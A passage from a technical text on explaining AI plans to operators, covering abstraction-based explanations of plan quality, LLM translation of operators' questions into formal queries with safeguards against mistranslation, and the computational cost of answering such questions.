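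Even someone who knows all the facts may be unable to work out what follows from them. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, tested whether a simplified model helps. Participants read an explanation of why a trip to catch a flight couldn't take less than an hour, then had to say how to speed it up. One group of 30 read about 1,500 characters based on a simplified model, and another group of 30 read about 4,600 characters describing the full model.

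Participants who answered correctly took an average of 238 seconds with the simplified model and 394 with the full one. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Of the original 30 people in each group, 22 answered correctly with the simplified model and 18 with the full one, but nine people in the full-model group ran out of time or failed a check that they had read the instructions. Excluding such cases from both groups leaves 22 correct out of 27 for the simplified model and 18 out of 21 for the full one. Those who finished with the full model therefore understood the explanation about as well, and they were slightly more satisfied with it, at 90% compared with 85%.

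### Removing conditions until the costs match

Sreedharan and colleagues' 2019 method explains why a request is impossible, but not why a possible request makes the plan worse. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) explain both in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences*. Their method removes the same conditions from the original task and from the task constrained by the request, then plans both again. If the two new plans are equally good, the removed conditions were a cause of the original difference in quality.

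The method doesn't require the person's model, because it explains the difference between two plans rather than two models. In the truck example, the system removes the weight limit from both tasks. Truck 2 then crosses the bridge and matches truck 1's time, so the limit explains the delay.

A simplified version of a task that still allows every original plan is an *abstraction*. The bridge example comes from Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), who also define two measures for judging an abstraction $\alpha$. Let $\pi$ be the original plan, $\pi^c$ the alternative plan, and $\pi_\alpha$ and $\pi^c_\alpha$ the corresponding plans after the simplification. $M(\pi)$ is a plan's cost, and $D(\pi_1, \pi_2) = |M(\pi_1) - M(\pi_2)|$ is the difference in cost between two plans. The *degree of convergence* measures how much of the original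 difference disappears:

$$\mathrm{Conv} = 1 - \frac{D(\pi_\alpha, \pi^c_\alpha)}{D(\pi, \pi^c)}$$

The *degree of perturbation* measures how much the simplification changes the cost of the original plan:

$$\mathrm{Pert} = \frac{D(\pi, \pi_\alpha)}{M(\pi)}$$

The table shows both measures for the trucks. The numbers are illustrative, and for the last row we assume that the plans consist only of loading and driving.

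| Removed from both tasks | Truck 1 | Truck 2 | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 min | 55 min | | |
| Weight limit | 40 min | 40 min | 1 − 0/15 = 1 | 0/40 = 0 |
| Loading times | 36 min | 46 min | 1 − 10/15 ≈ 0.33 | 4/40 = 0.1 |
| Loading and driving times | 0 min | 0 min | 1 − 0/15 = 1 | 40/40 = 1 |

Removing the weight limit closes the whole gap and leaves truck 1's time unchanged. Loading accounts for a third of the gap, because it takes 9 minutes with truck 2 and 4 with truck 1. Closing the gap isn't enough to explain it. In the last row, the two plans take the same time only because every action takes no time, so the operator learns nothing about the trucks.

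If the constrained task has no plan to measure, Krarup and colleagues substitute $D(\pi, \pi^c) = M(\pi) + \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a deliberately large number. This makes partial convergence hard to interpret, because its value depends on the choice of $\gamma$. If the original plan takes 40 minutes and a simplification makes the alternative possible in 100, convergence is about 0.94 when $\gamma$ is 1,000 and over 0.999 when it is 100,000. For impossible requests, it is safer to check only whether convergence is exactly 1.

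Both measures also depend on the planner finding good plans. If it doesn't find the 40-minute route for truck 2 when the weight limit is removed, the system won't identify the limit as the cause.

Even perfect scores on both measures don't guarantee a sensible explanation. In the 2024 paper, a refrigerated truck can deliver meat and cereal in 25 minutes, while an ordinary truck takes 35 because it has to deliver the meat first, before it spoils. Of the 585 combinations of removals the search tried, 489 made the two delivery times roughly equal, and eight tied for best. One removes the rule that the meat spoils after 22 minutes, which is a good explanation. Another removes the fact that records which truck the food is in, so the planner keeps the meat fresh in the refrigerated truck at the depot while the ordinary truck delivers it.

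### How people explain the difference

Krarup and colleagues had 20 people write their own explanations for the 2026 study to find out which explanations seem natural. Each participant worked through four tasks, which were delivering food, taking pictures with a satellite, building houses and collecting samples with a rover. They read a description of each task in ordinary language and saw its optimal plan. The researchers then added a constraint that made the plan worse or the task impossible, and asked participants to explain why. Two questions per task produced 160 explanations of 7 to 88 words.

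For each explanation, the researchers worked out which conditions were given as the cause, removed them from the formal task and planned again. They found 265 such abstractions, counting repeats.

| What the researchers expected | What they found | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations correspond to abstractions | 151 of 160 did | Yes |
| The abstractions close the whole gap | 159 of 265 did | Yes |
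| Those that close it leave the original plan's cost unchanged | 127 of 159 did | Yes |
| Each explanation uses a single abstraction | 71 of 151 did | No (p = 0.26) |
| People draw on the task, the question and the plans, and on reasoning about them | These sources accounted for 88% of the text | Yes, though without a significance test |
| People give causes and don't just describe the differences | 123 of 160 did | Yes |

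The "yes" results that were tested differed from an even split at the 0.01 significance level. But the tests treat every explanation or abstraction as independent, although they came from only 20 people. Krarup and colleagues present the study as exploratory, and the exact percentages could easily change with other tasks.

The results support choosing abstractions with full convergence and no perturbation. Krarup and colleagues also recommend keeping explanations minimal, but the study supports that less strongly, because more than half of the explanations that used abstractions used at least two.

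The food delivery task suggests why. Asked why the ordinary truck takes longer, 12 participants mentioned the lack of refrigeration, 11 the time limit on the meat and 16 the longer drive. Removing any one of these eliminates the delay, so a search for the smallest explanation stops after one. But people often connect them, explaining that the truck isn't refrigerated and the meat would spoil on the quicker route, so the driver has to take the slower one. A system could use the smallest abstraction to find the cause, then explain step by step how it makes the plan take longer.

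A system shouldn't copy people's explanations without checking them, because 48 of the 265 abstractions had no effect on the gap. Twenty-seven of these came from one question about the satellite. Many participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, but the satellite can do this while it does other things. The actual cause was that the first instrument can't take visible-light images. A system can catch such mistakes by removing the supposed cause and planning again.

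The study also shows only what people write when they explain a plan, and they may need something different when they read an explanation. An operator who didn't build the task might need more background than these participants included.

A companion paper, *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), uses these preferences to guide the search. For example, once a set of removals closes the gap, the search doesn't add to it, because further removals can only increase the perturbation. The first abstraction that closed the gap took an average of 218 to 323 seconds to find, depending on the version of the search. The first that also left the original cost unchanged took 327 to 429 seconds. The constraints were random, and nobody tested the resulting explanations on readers. At these speeds, a system should show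 the alternative plan as soon as it has one and add the reason when the search finishes.

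## Letting operators ask in their own words

The methods described so far all start from a formal question, such as "How can $Q$ be satisfied?", where $Q$ is cooking. Operators can build that question by choosing from menus, or they can type it in their own words and leave the translation to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language.

### Menus or free text

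IPEXCO offers both. In the menu version, the user picks a listed question about a missed goal, and the system returns every conflict or correction set in a fixed sentence. Users add goals through templates. Eifler and Fouilhé let each template's author limit which objects users can choose, for example to packages that aren't already in the truck, which prevents many meaningless goals.

With menus, the system receives exactly the question the user selected. But someone has to write goal templates for each new domain, and people can ask only what that person foresaw. Users also have to ask about missed goals one at a time, and the full list of conflicts may be too long to read.

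Free text removes these limits, but users then have to think of the questions. *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* describes a pilot in which 70 people planned a family's afternoon. The 36 people with free text asked an average of 2.5 questions, mostly about why they couldn't reach all their goals together. The 34 people with menus averaged 10.5 questions and asked a wider variety. Free-text users complained about the typing and the wait. Replies took about 5 seconds on average and sometimes more than 10. The system had computed every conflict in advance, so the language models must have caused most of the delay.

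People may also choose not to use a chat function. In *LLM-Mediated XAI Explanations*, Grimm, Rubart and colleagues (2026) studied an AI adviser that helps people judge possible misinformation. Users rarely tried its chat function because its benefits were unclear and they feared it would confuse them.

Free text has a much clearer advantage over typed commands. Horn and Gnad, in *A Natural Language Copilot for Interactive Plan Space Exploration*, added a language model to PlanPilot, a tool that expects input such as `+~occurs(action((stack,a,b)),4)`. Ten people with no planning experience did twelve tasks about plans for stacking blocks, once with each version. On average, they solved all twelve in about 16 minutes with the language model and 9.5 in 45 minutes with the commands. The failures all came from syntax errors and crashes, so the result is better evidence about the commands than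 about chat in general. Two participants still preferred the commands, which gave faster and more compact answers.

In response to the pilot, Fouilhé and colleagues added suggested questions that users can click instead of typing. These are probably a better starting point for most operators than an empty text box.

### One question from start to finish

In their system, four language-model components surround an exact computation of goal conflicts. All four use the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, with different instructions and 5 to 12 worked examples each. Suppose a parent has a plan that includes shopping and the match but leaves out cooking:

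1. The *question suggester* reads which goals the parent has enforced and which the plan reaches or misses. It writes one to three questions, which appear as buttons. The parent ignores them and types, "How can I find time to cook dinner?"
2. The *question translator* compares the message with the six question types and with the goals entered so far. It returns the type "How can $Q$ be satisfied?" and the goal "cooking".
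3. The *goal translator* would write a temporal-logic formula if the parent had mentioned a new goal, such as never taking the children shopping. Cooking is already a goal, so the system skips this step.
4. The *conflict computation* applies the rule for that type of question and returns {match}.
5. The *explanation translator* receives the parent's message, the formal question and the result, and writes, "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

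The suggester and the three translators are language models and can make mistakes. The conflict computation is an exact algorithm, so its result is correct for whatever formal question it receives.

Not every message goes through the whole sequence. The question translator's output determines which of four routes it takes:

- If the user asks what the system can do, or writes something it can't understand or doesn't support, the question translator replies itself.
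- If the message follows up on an earlier answer, such as "Which goal appears in all of those conflicts?", it goes straight to the explanation translator.
- If the question concerns goals the system already knows, or no particular goal, it goes to the conflict computation.
- If it mentions a new goal, it goes through the goal translator first.

The explanation translator always receives both the conflicts and the correction sets, so a user who has asked why a goal is missing can then ask how to fix that without waiting for a new computation. Each component keeps its own record of the conversation and starts a new one whenever the user moves to another round. This prevents facts from different rounds from getting mixed up, but it also means a user can't refer back to "the other option you mentioned" after changing the enforced goals.

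The language models work only with lists of goals and conflicts, not the plan itself, so they can't explain why the parent drives to the gym before going home.

### How well the parts worked

Fouilhé and colleagues tested this version on 66 of the 131 people in a comparison with menus. They checked 100 randomly chosen questions, and the question translator had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 95%.

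Accuracy was probably lower for typed questions. Users took 61.7% of their questions from the suggestions, which the same language model had written with the six question types in its instructions. If the sample had the same mix and all nine errors came from typed questions, the translator got only about 29 of 38 typed questions (76%) right. Current models should do better, though, because GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from April 2025, chosen partly for speed and cost.

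Users asked 11.4 questions on average, which became 41.7 formal queries. This was partly because the system turns a popular suggested question, "Can I enforce any other goals while keeping the current goals enforced?", into one query for each goal that isn't enforced. In the trial each query was only a lookup, but in a system that computes conflicts on demand, one click could start several long computations.

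Splitting a question this way can also mislead the user. Suppose the parent has enforced only shopping, the plan reaches no other goal, and the parent asks what they could add. The system checks cooking and the match separately and correctly finds that each is possible. If the explanation translator then writes "you can add cooking and the match", the parent will reasonably conclude that both fit together. The system should also check all the possible additions together, or tell the user that it has checked them only one at a time.

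The published question totals don't match the per-user averages. At 11.4 questions each, 66 users would have asked about 750, but Fouilhé and colleagues calculated the 61.7% from a total of 1,679, or about 25 per user. The pilot has a similar gap, with 134 questions from 36 users who averaged 2.5, or about 90 in all. Neither paper gives a reason. One guess is that the totals include the practice task and the averages cover only the main one. Until this is resolved, the 61.7% is best read as a share of all the questions collected, and multiplying the average by the number of users is not a reliable way to estimate how often people clicked on suggestions.

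Suggestions also influence what people ask. Users of the language-model version asked "can" questions far more than any other type, probably because the suggester offered them so often. The suggester draws only on the goals in the system, so it won't prompt an operator to ask whether the model has left something out.

### Similar systems for supply chains and courses

Other researchers have combined language models with exact programs in a similar way. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) introduced OptiGuide, which answers questions about supply plans produced by optimisation software. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) gives typical questions, such as what it would cost if demand rose by 15%, or whether the company could still meet demand if a factory closed. Guided by a large collection of example questions and their code answers, the language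 model turns the question into code that can run the optimisation software again. This is close to adding a foil to a planning task and running the planner again.

OptiGuide averaged 93% accuracy with GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, and Microsoft used the system for planning server deployments in its Azure cloud service. That figure isn't comparable with the question translator's 91%, because OptiGuide had to write working code, while the translator only had to pick from six question types and a list of known goals.

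*TRACE-CS* (2024) covers course scheduling, where a student might ask, "Why course X instead of course Y?" A language model interprets the question, a logic program derives the explanation from the scheduling rules, and the language model puts that explanation into words. The logical explanation is provably correct, but the language model could still misinterpret the question or misstate the answer. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) applies a similar combination to contrastive explanations for real-world optimisation software.

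### A correct answer to another question

Most of the translator's errors in the trial were routing errors. Sometimes it requested clarification unnecessarily, which only meant the user had to send another message. More seriously, it sometimes treated a new question as a follow-up, so the explanation translator based its answer on conflicts computed for a different question.

An attentive user could notice this, because the interface shows how the system understood the question before a newly computed answer, but not before a direct reply or an answer to a follow-up. Few users would know what the missing line means, so an interface should label those answers "based on the previous result".

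A mistranslated goal is harder to notice. Suppose the parent adds a rule that if they cook dinner, they must also go shopping. The goal translator reverses it, so that going shopping requires cooking. Cooking clashes with the match, so the exact algorithm finds a conflict between the rule, shopping and the match. The parent is told that they can't have all three and gives one up. Under the rule they stated, all three were possible, because they could go shopping and to the match without cooking.

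The trial provides no evidence about such errors, because Fouilhé and colleagues switched the goal translator off. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) did test language models on translating sentences into temporal logic, and found that current models translated most of its requirements correctly, often within a few attempts. But for one requirement, they often got the if-then the wrong way round, as in the parent's example. Another requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. The models often included the rule for the speaker but left out the rule for the listeners, or the reverse.

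Automatic checks catch few of these errors, because a formula can be valid and still have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translation system whose output was grammatically correct 93.7% of the time. Of all the output, 86.2% passed that check and two others, which tested whether any course of events could satisfy the formula and whether the formula was trivial. Yet only 27.8% of the output had the intended meaning, so at least two thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got the meaning right 15.4% of the time. The general-purpose models tested are now old, so their scores don't show what current ones can do, but any model that makes mistakes can still produce valid formulas with the wrong meaning.

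According to *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), models translate requests into formulas less successfully as the formulas grow larger and contain more layers of conditions about time, while the length of the request matters less consistently. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that accuracy dropped severely when formulas had to refer to the objects of a particular world. Planning systems always need such references, since a goal about "the second truck" is useless until the system has identified which truck that is.

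### A summary that leaves something out

The explanation translator can also distort a correct result. Its instructions include an example with five conflicts:

- Alice's basketball, Alice going out with friends, and the laundry
- Alice going out and cooking lunch
- the laundry and cooking lunch
- Alice's basketball and cooking lunch
- Alice's homework and Alice going out

Suppose a summary omits the last conflict. The parent could then decide to drop lunch and basketball, which resolves the other four. The planner would still report that no plan exists, because Alice can't both do her homework and go out. The parent would discover the error only after another round, which matters if the approval meeting is about to start.

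Operators may never notice other errors. The example has four correction sets, and the smallest drops lunch and Alice's outing. If the summary mentions only a correction set of three goals, the parent can follow it, get a working plan and never learn that they gave up more than necessary. An invented conflict is similarly hard to notice, because the parent drops a goal for no reason and the next plan works.

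Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure how faithful the summaries were, which they considered hard. A team could still run a useful test before deployment, because it has the exact conflicts to check against. It could show people only the summaries, ask which goals they would drop, and check whether dropping those goals makes the rest reachable and whether any of them could have been kept.

In Horn and Gnad's logs, a more recent model, ChatGPT-5.4, still makes mistakes when it only has to send commands and report the results. In one case it gave a number that contradicted PlanPilot's output. When asked for the option that would leave the most plans, it sometimes picked one that left fewer. When a tester switched to German, the model confused lifting a requirement with forbidding an action. Participants recovered from these errors by asking again, which only works if the user notices the error.

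### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is to show the operator the formal question in plain words before they rely on the answer. In an example from Fouilhé and colleagues, a user asks to deliver package 2 before package 0. The system restates this as a requirement that package 0 not reach Lopez until package 2 has reached Jones. The user never mentioned Lopez or Jones, so the restatement shows them what the system filled in.

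However, in this design the language model writes the formula and its restatement in the same reply, so it can restate the user's wish correctly and still get the formula wrong. The restatement should therefore come from the formula alone. For the six question types, ordinary code can insert the goals' names into fixed sentences. For a new goal, a separate call to the language model, without the user's words in the prompt, can translate the formula back.

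Some people will skim even a good restatement, so for important goals the system can also show an example. It could show the parent an afternoon schedule with shopping and no cooking, and ask whether it breaks the rule. If the parent says no but the schedule violates the formula, the translation is wrong. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* uses the same idea to grade translations automatically, with sample sequences of events that should satisfy or violate each formula.

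The exact result should stay available beneath the summary. In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, users can't see the list of conflicts, and the explanation translator is instructed not to refer to it. An operator who has to defend a plan should be able to open that list, even if it takes up extra space. Ordinary code should also do any counting or ranking, so the language model only has to report the result. Horn and Gnad suggest repeating important queries and comparing the results, or making the model copy values directly from the output.

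They also gave the model fixed recipes for common requests. It always sends the same command for "show me the current plan", for example, however the user phrases the request. The recipes made the system more consistent, though the model still had to match each request to the right recipe.

Finally, the system has to be able to reject goals that the available facts and objects can't express. Fouilhé and colleagues' goal translator should return "unsupported" in these cases. Without that option, a question about wear on Jerry's battery might be translated into one about Jerry's driving distance, and the operator would get a precise answer to the wrong question. Their question translator also replies directly whenever the user's meaning is unclear. This probably contributed to the unnecessary requests for clarification in the trial, but an extra message does much less harm than a decision based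 on a misunderstood question.

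## Why answers take long

The family's planning chatbot could look up its answers, but an operator who adds a new goal or proposes a different action usually has to wait for the planner. The wait may last a fraction of a second or longer than the approval meeting, depending mainly on whether the system has to find one plan, prove that no plan exists, or do either of these many times.

### Finding one plan

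Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size, in the worst case. Problems in the class NP, such as a giant sudoku, can be hard to solve, but their solutions are quick to check. Planning is generally harder, partly because the plan can be enormous. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves discs one at a time between three pegs. With 20 discs this takes 1,048,575 moves, and each extra disc roughly doubles the number, yet the PDDL description fits on a page.

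Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*, even in a simple formalism where every fact is true or false. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. No known method solves them all quickly, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

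If the model contains numbers that can grow without limit, no program can determine for every planning task whether a plan exists, even with unlimited time. Actions that raise two counters, lower them and test them for zero are enough to simulate any computer program. A planner that could always determine whether a plan exists could therefore also determine whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible. A battery with 100 charge levels doesn't cause this problem, because the number of possible states is still finite.

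These results describe the worst case, and planners solve many practical tasks in seconds. But the worst case is why a vendor can't promise a complete answer to every question within, say, a minute.

To answer a "why not" question, the planner has to search again, normally without reusing anything from the first search. If the original plan took four minutes to find, the answer will probably take about as long, though it can take much less or much more time.

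### Proving that no plan exists

A planner can stop as soon as it finds a plan, but to prove that no plan exists, it has to rule out every possibility. If it ignores timing, a computer can go through the warehouse's roughly 119,000 arrangements quickly. Adding a third robot and a third pallet raises that number to about five million. Good planners can rule out large groups of arrangements at once, but sometimes they still have to examine most of the arrangements.

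The same applies to proving that an alternative plan is the best of its kind.

To establish that four goals form a conflict, a system must prove that no plan reaches all four, then find a plan for each set of three. Eifler shows that deciding whether a set of goals is a conflict is PSPACE-complete.

### Searching for the smallest explanation

Model reconciliation adds another search, because the system has to test each candidate explanation by planning. Finding the shortest explanation is difficult, although listing every difference between the planner's model and the operator's is easy.

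Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, worked out how hard this is when the system already has the plan it needs to explain. They assume that every action costs the same, so the best plan is the shortest. The question is then whether there is a set of $k$ corrections $E$ such that

$$\pi \text{ works in } \Pi^H + E, \quad \text{and every shorter } \pi' \text{ fails in } \Pi^H + E.$$

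The problem has the form "there is an $E$ such that for all $\pi'$...". Problems of this form make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, and Sreedharan and colleagues proved that this one is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The class lies between NP and PSPACE, so finding the shortest explanation is probably easier in the worst case than planning from scratch.

That comparison makes explanation look easier, as they point out, because the given plan limits how far the search has to go. If a planner also only has to find a plan no longer than the given one, its problem is only NP-complete. With the same limit, explaining a plan is probably harder than finding one.

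In *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) timed the search on 20 tasks from four standard domains. They made five faulty versions of each task, with five random errors in the starting state. The usual method, which tries single corrections, then pairs and so on, solved all 100 problems, taking 2 to 50 seconds on average depending on the task.

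Another method turns the whole problem into a game between two players, in which one picks the corrections and the other looks for a shorter plan. It also solved all 100 problems, but its average times ranged from 0.2 to 328 seconds. An older method based on hitting sets solved 70 within the 30-minute limit.

The times of two to 50 seconds are for cases with five errors, which allow only 32 possible sets of corrections. If the shortest explanation has three facts, the usual method checks at most 26 of those sets before it finds one. With 20 errors, it might have to check 1,351. A new employee could easily have 20 gaps in their knowledge of a real operation, so these times are closer to a lower limit than to a forecast.

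Searching through parts of a foil also gets slower as the foil grows, because the number of subsets doubles with each added action, from 16 for four actions to 1,024 for ten. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, the search took about 8 seconds for a foil with one clash and 30 seconds for the fire chief's four actions, which contain two.

### How quickly goal conflicts multiply

A set of $n$ goals has $2^n$ subsets. The main task in the trial by Fouilhé and colleagues had 19 goals, which have 524,288 subsets. Testing each subset with a separate 25-second planning run would take about 152 days.

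There can't be as many conflicts as subsets, because no conflict can contain another. The largest possible number occurs when all the conflicts are about half the size of the full set. For 19 goals that is

$$\binom{19}{9} = 92{,}378.$$

The trial task's 224 conflicts and 313 correction sets are far below that limit. The practice task, with 8 goals, had 2 conflicts and 6 correction sets, out of a possible 70 of each.

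The exact algorithms skip subsets whose result follows from earlier tests, but they still have to run too many tests. With a tight budget, systematic strengthening, which adds goals one at a time, tested up to a third of the subsets on average. With 19 goals, testing a third of the subsets at 25 seconds each would take about 50 days.

Computing the reachable states once, instead of planning again for every subset, saves more time. Within the same time limit, Eifler could analyse about 200 more of the 1,443 tasks this way than with separate planning runs.

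Even so, with 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per task, the best version for each budget ran out of time or memory on many tasks. Each budget was a fraction of the lowest known cost of reaching all the goals.

| Budget | Tasks with all conflicts found | Share of 1,443 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the full cost | 1,119 | 78% |
| Half | 880 | 61% |
| Three quarters | 719 | 50% |

A larger budget makes the analysis harder because the rover, truck or robot can reach more states, and the algorithm has to explore them. An operator who gets extra fuel may therefore wait longer to learn which goals still conflict.

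The algorithms do reasonably well compared with ordinary oversubscription planning, which looks only for one plan that reaches as many goals as possible. Eifler's best versions solved over 50 more tasks than the leading oversubscription planner with each of the two smaller budgets, but 29 fewer with the largest. A program that has to exhaust the search to prove that one plan is the best needs little extra computation to find all the conflicts as well.

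Most tasks had few conflicts. Of the tasks the algorithms could analyse under all three budgets, half had fewer than six or seven conflicts. The largest number was 74,613, in a task where a robot carries balls between rooms. This is the number of ways to choose 6 balls from 22, which suggests that the robot could move any five of the 22 balls but never six. If so, a system that recognised interchangeable goals could answer "you can move at most five balls" instead of listing all 74,613 conflicts.

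Computing conflicts only for the operator's question also shrinks the problem. If the operator insists on two of 19 goals, the number of goal subsets falls from 524,288 to 131,072.

### Timing 840 questions

Krarup and colleagues measured how much their seven kinds of question slow a planner down. They used four tasks from each of three competition domains, which involve organising a crew's work, stacking crates with trucks and hoists (Depots), and moving passengers in elevators. They generated ten random questions of each kind for each task, or 840 in all. The planner, POPF, had three minutes per question, or six for the slowest Depots task.

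The planning time added by each question was the time POPF took to find its first plan for the constrained task minus the time it took for the original task. The median added time was below 4 seconds for every task. Questions about time windows and shifted actions tended to add the most, with medians of about 1.1 and 1.2 seconds for two of these types. Questions that removed or replaced an action typically added almost nothing.

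Both extremes came from the slowest Depots task. Removing an action added 117 seconds to POPF's planning time, while replacing one cut it from 245.06 seconds to about 0.04. Perhaps the replaced action came near the end of the plan, which left POPF little to do, or the change steered it away from an unpromising part of the search.

POPF found no plan for 86 of the 840 questions within the time limit. From the rest, Krarup and colleagues concluded that the encodings have no significant effect on planning time, and that a user will wait on average less than 4 seconds longer for an answer than for the original plan.

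### What the four seconds leave out

The 4 seconds apply only to the first plan, which may be poor. POPF then keeps searching for better ones, and Krarup and colleagues compared plan quality using the best plan found in the full three or six minutes. An operator who wants a fair comparison between two plans would have to wait that long too. In the earlier example, with ten questions to ask before a meeting, three minutes was all the time available for asking, planning and reading.

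Replacing an action added the least planning time, but on average it worsened the plan more than any other kind of change. In one crew task, a replacement lengthened a plan of 2,880 time units by 2,541.

The medians also leave out the 86 failures, since a search that never finished has no finishing time. Those failures weren't spread evenly:

| What the question required | Unsolved, out of 120 | Times people asked it in the earlier study |
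|---|---|---|
| Remove an action | 30 | 75 |
| Use an action inside a time window or not at all | 18 | 6 |
| Use an action inside a time window | 13 | 2 |
| Move an action earlier or later | 11 | 6 |
| Reverse the order of two actions | 9 | 10 |
| Add an action | 5 | 17 |
| Replace an action at a given moment | 0 | 35 |

Removal questions were the type people asked most, and they were also the most likely to fail. A quarter of them got no plan, although the median delay for this type was only 0.02 seconds. If the mix of question types had matched what people asked, about 14% of all questions would have failed instead of 10%.

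All 20 removal questions about the two smallest crew tasks failed. The plan for the first task had only 12 actions, and probably all of them were necessary. If so, POPF was searching for a plan that didn't exist and couldn't prove that none did. An operator asking "why is this action here?" would have waited three minutes and learned nothing certain, even if the answer was simply that the goals can't be reached without that action.

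On the slowest Depots task, 29 of the 70 questions failed. The published median covers only the 41 successes, so it is the time of the 21st fastest. If we count the failures as slower than the successes, the median for all 70 lies between the 35th and 36th fastest. This is apparently the only task for which the typical question saved time, by about a minute, and counting the failures would make that saving shrink or disappear.

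Krarup and colleagues discarded any question that POPF proved impossible and generated another. That makes sense for comparing plans, but operators can't know in advance which of their requests are impossible, and the experiment didn't measure how long they would wait for the planner to prove it.

The questions were also random, to test the encodings across a wide range of cases. People tend to ask about actions that look odd to them. Such an action may be one that the rest of the plan depends on, or one that the planner could easily drop, and random questions can't show which is more common.

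The paper also claims that task difficulty doesn't affect the added time, citing a statistical test that found the added times for easy and hard tasks "statistically equal with p < 0.05". A p-value that low normally indicates a difference. Even if the test found none, that wouldn't show the times are equal, because a real difference can go undetected in noisy data. To support the claim, the researchers would have to decide how large a difference would matter to an operator, say ten seconds, and show that the true difference is smaller.

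When POPF could solve the constrained task in the experiment, the extra facts and conditions rarely slowed it down much. This supports the narrower conclusion that the encodings themselves add little computation time and the long waits come from the planning.

### Twelve questions in a row

In a second experiment, Krarup and colleagues tested chains of up to 12 random questions on each of 30 tasks, with five minutes of planning per question. They left out replacements because these shorten the remaining task and would have hidden the effect of the other questions.

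Twenty of the 30 tasks could still be solved after all 12 questions. The other ten failed earlier, three of them before the sixth question. In the researchers' user study, participants with the full interface asked an average of about five questions, so a conversation of that length would have worked for most of the tasks.

By the last question, the time taken had increased by less than 30 seconds in most of the crew and air-travel tasks. In most of the elevator tasks it had increased by 50 to 100 seconds, which an operator would notice. Often a single question caused a large jump, and in some tasks a later question brought the time back down. Krarup and colleagues conclude that the time depends less on the number of requirements than on which ones they are.

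This probably holds for the tasks they tested, but they chose tasks the planner could handle. They replaced the Depots domain because the planner could solve too few of its tasks in the time available, and skipped four elevator tasks for the same reason. They also discarded questions that were provably impossible, as before.

A separate statistical test for each task compared planning times before and after each added question. Four tasks showed a significant increase and 26 didn't. But three of the tasks got no further than two or four questions, and with so few comparisons the test can't give a significant result at the usual 5% level, even if every question made planning slower. The three tasks that broke down soonest therefore had to be counted among the 26. The test also leaves out the question on which the planner finally failed, because that question has no planning time.

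### The phase transition

The sudden jumps fit a pattern called a *phase transition*, which Hogg, Huberman and Williams discussed in 1996. Problems with few constraints tend to be easy because they have many solutions and the search soon finds one, and problems with far too many constraints tend to be easy because the search quickly runs into a contradiction. The hardest problems usually lie near the boundary between the two, where there are very few solutions or none, and the search can run for a long time before it finds a solution or rules one out.

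Suppose the warehouse operator sets a deadline for delivering both pallets. Almost any sensible plan will meet a deadline of 60 time units. If the deadline is 5, the planner can quickly rule it out, because Jerry would barely have loaded a pallet and set off by then. A deadline of 20 is much harder to rule out because the best plan takes just over 20 units. Many partial plans seem able to meet it until they are nearly complete, and the planner has to show that every one of them is slightly too slow.

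An operator who keeps adding requirements moves the task towards this boundary. They may do this deliberately, because tightening a limit until no plan remains is a good way to find out what is possible. The most informative questions can therefore be the slowest to answer. A single question may also move a task across the boundary if it rules out the only easy way to reach a goal.

The time taken by the last answer is a poor guide to the next one, so a progress bar based on earlier questions would be misleading. It is better for the interface to show how long the planner has been searching and when the search will time out.

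### What makes a domain hard

More objects usually mean more possible actions and states. In one of Sreedharan and Bercher's domains, aeroplanes carry passengers between cities. The game-based method took 0.2 seconds on the domain's smallest task, which had 3,498 possible actions. It took 56 seconds with 7,020 actions and 328 seconds with 12,512. The usual method slowed down less, taking about 5, 17 and 50 seconds on the same three tasks.

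Task size alone is a poor predictor of how long an answer takes. In a delivery domain with drivers and trucks, the usual method averaged 50 seconds on a task with 462 actions and 4 seconds on one with 574. Times for the five versions of the smaller task had a standard deviation of 99 seconds, although the versions differed only in what the person misunderstood. A team should therefore time many questions about each task and look at the slowest answers as well as the average.

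Concurrency makes planning harder because the planner has to choose when each action starts as well as which actions to take. Even without overlap, ten independent actions can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Most of these orders may amount to the same plan, but a planner that doesn't detect this can waste time on many of them.

Each added robot multiplies the number of possible combinations of moves. If each robot has five possible moves, two robots have 25 combinations at each step and five robots have 3,125. The difficulty depends on how much the robots get in each other's way. The planner can handle robots in separate aisles one at a time, but in the ring-shaped warehouse Tom has to drive to sh2 just to let Jerry reach sh1. In a crowded space, a small request about one robot can force the planner to change the routes of all the others.

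Numeric quantities also increase the number of possible arrangements, even when their range is limited. If Tom's and Jerry's batteries each had 100 charge levels, the warehouse's 119,000 arrangements could become more than a billion. Many of those would never occur, but the planner would still need a way to identify them.

When an action can turn out in more than one way, the planner may need a policy that specifies what to do after each outcome, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. Ten actions with two possible outcomes each can unfold in 1,024 different ways.

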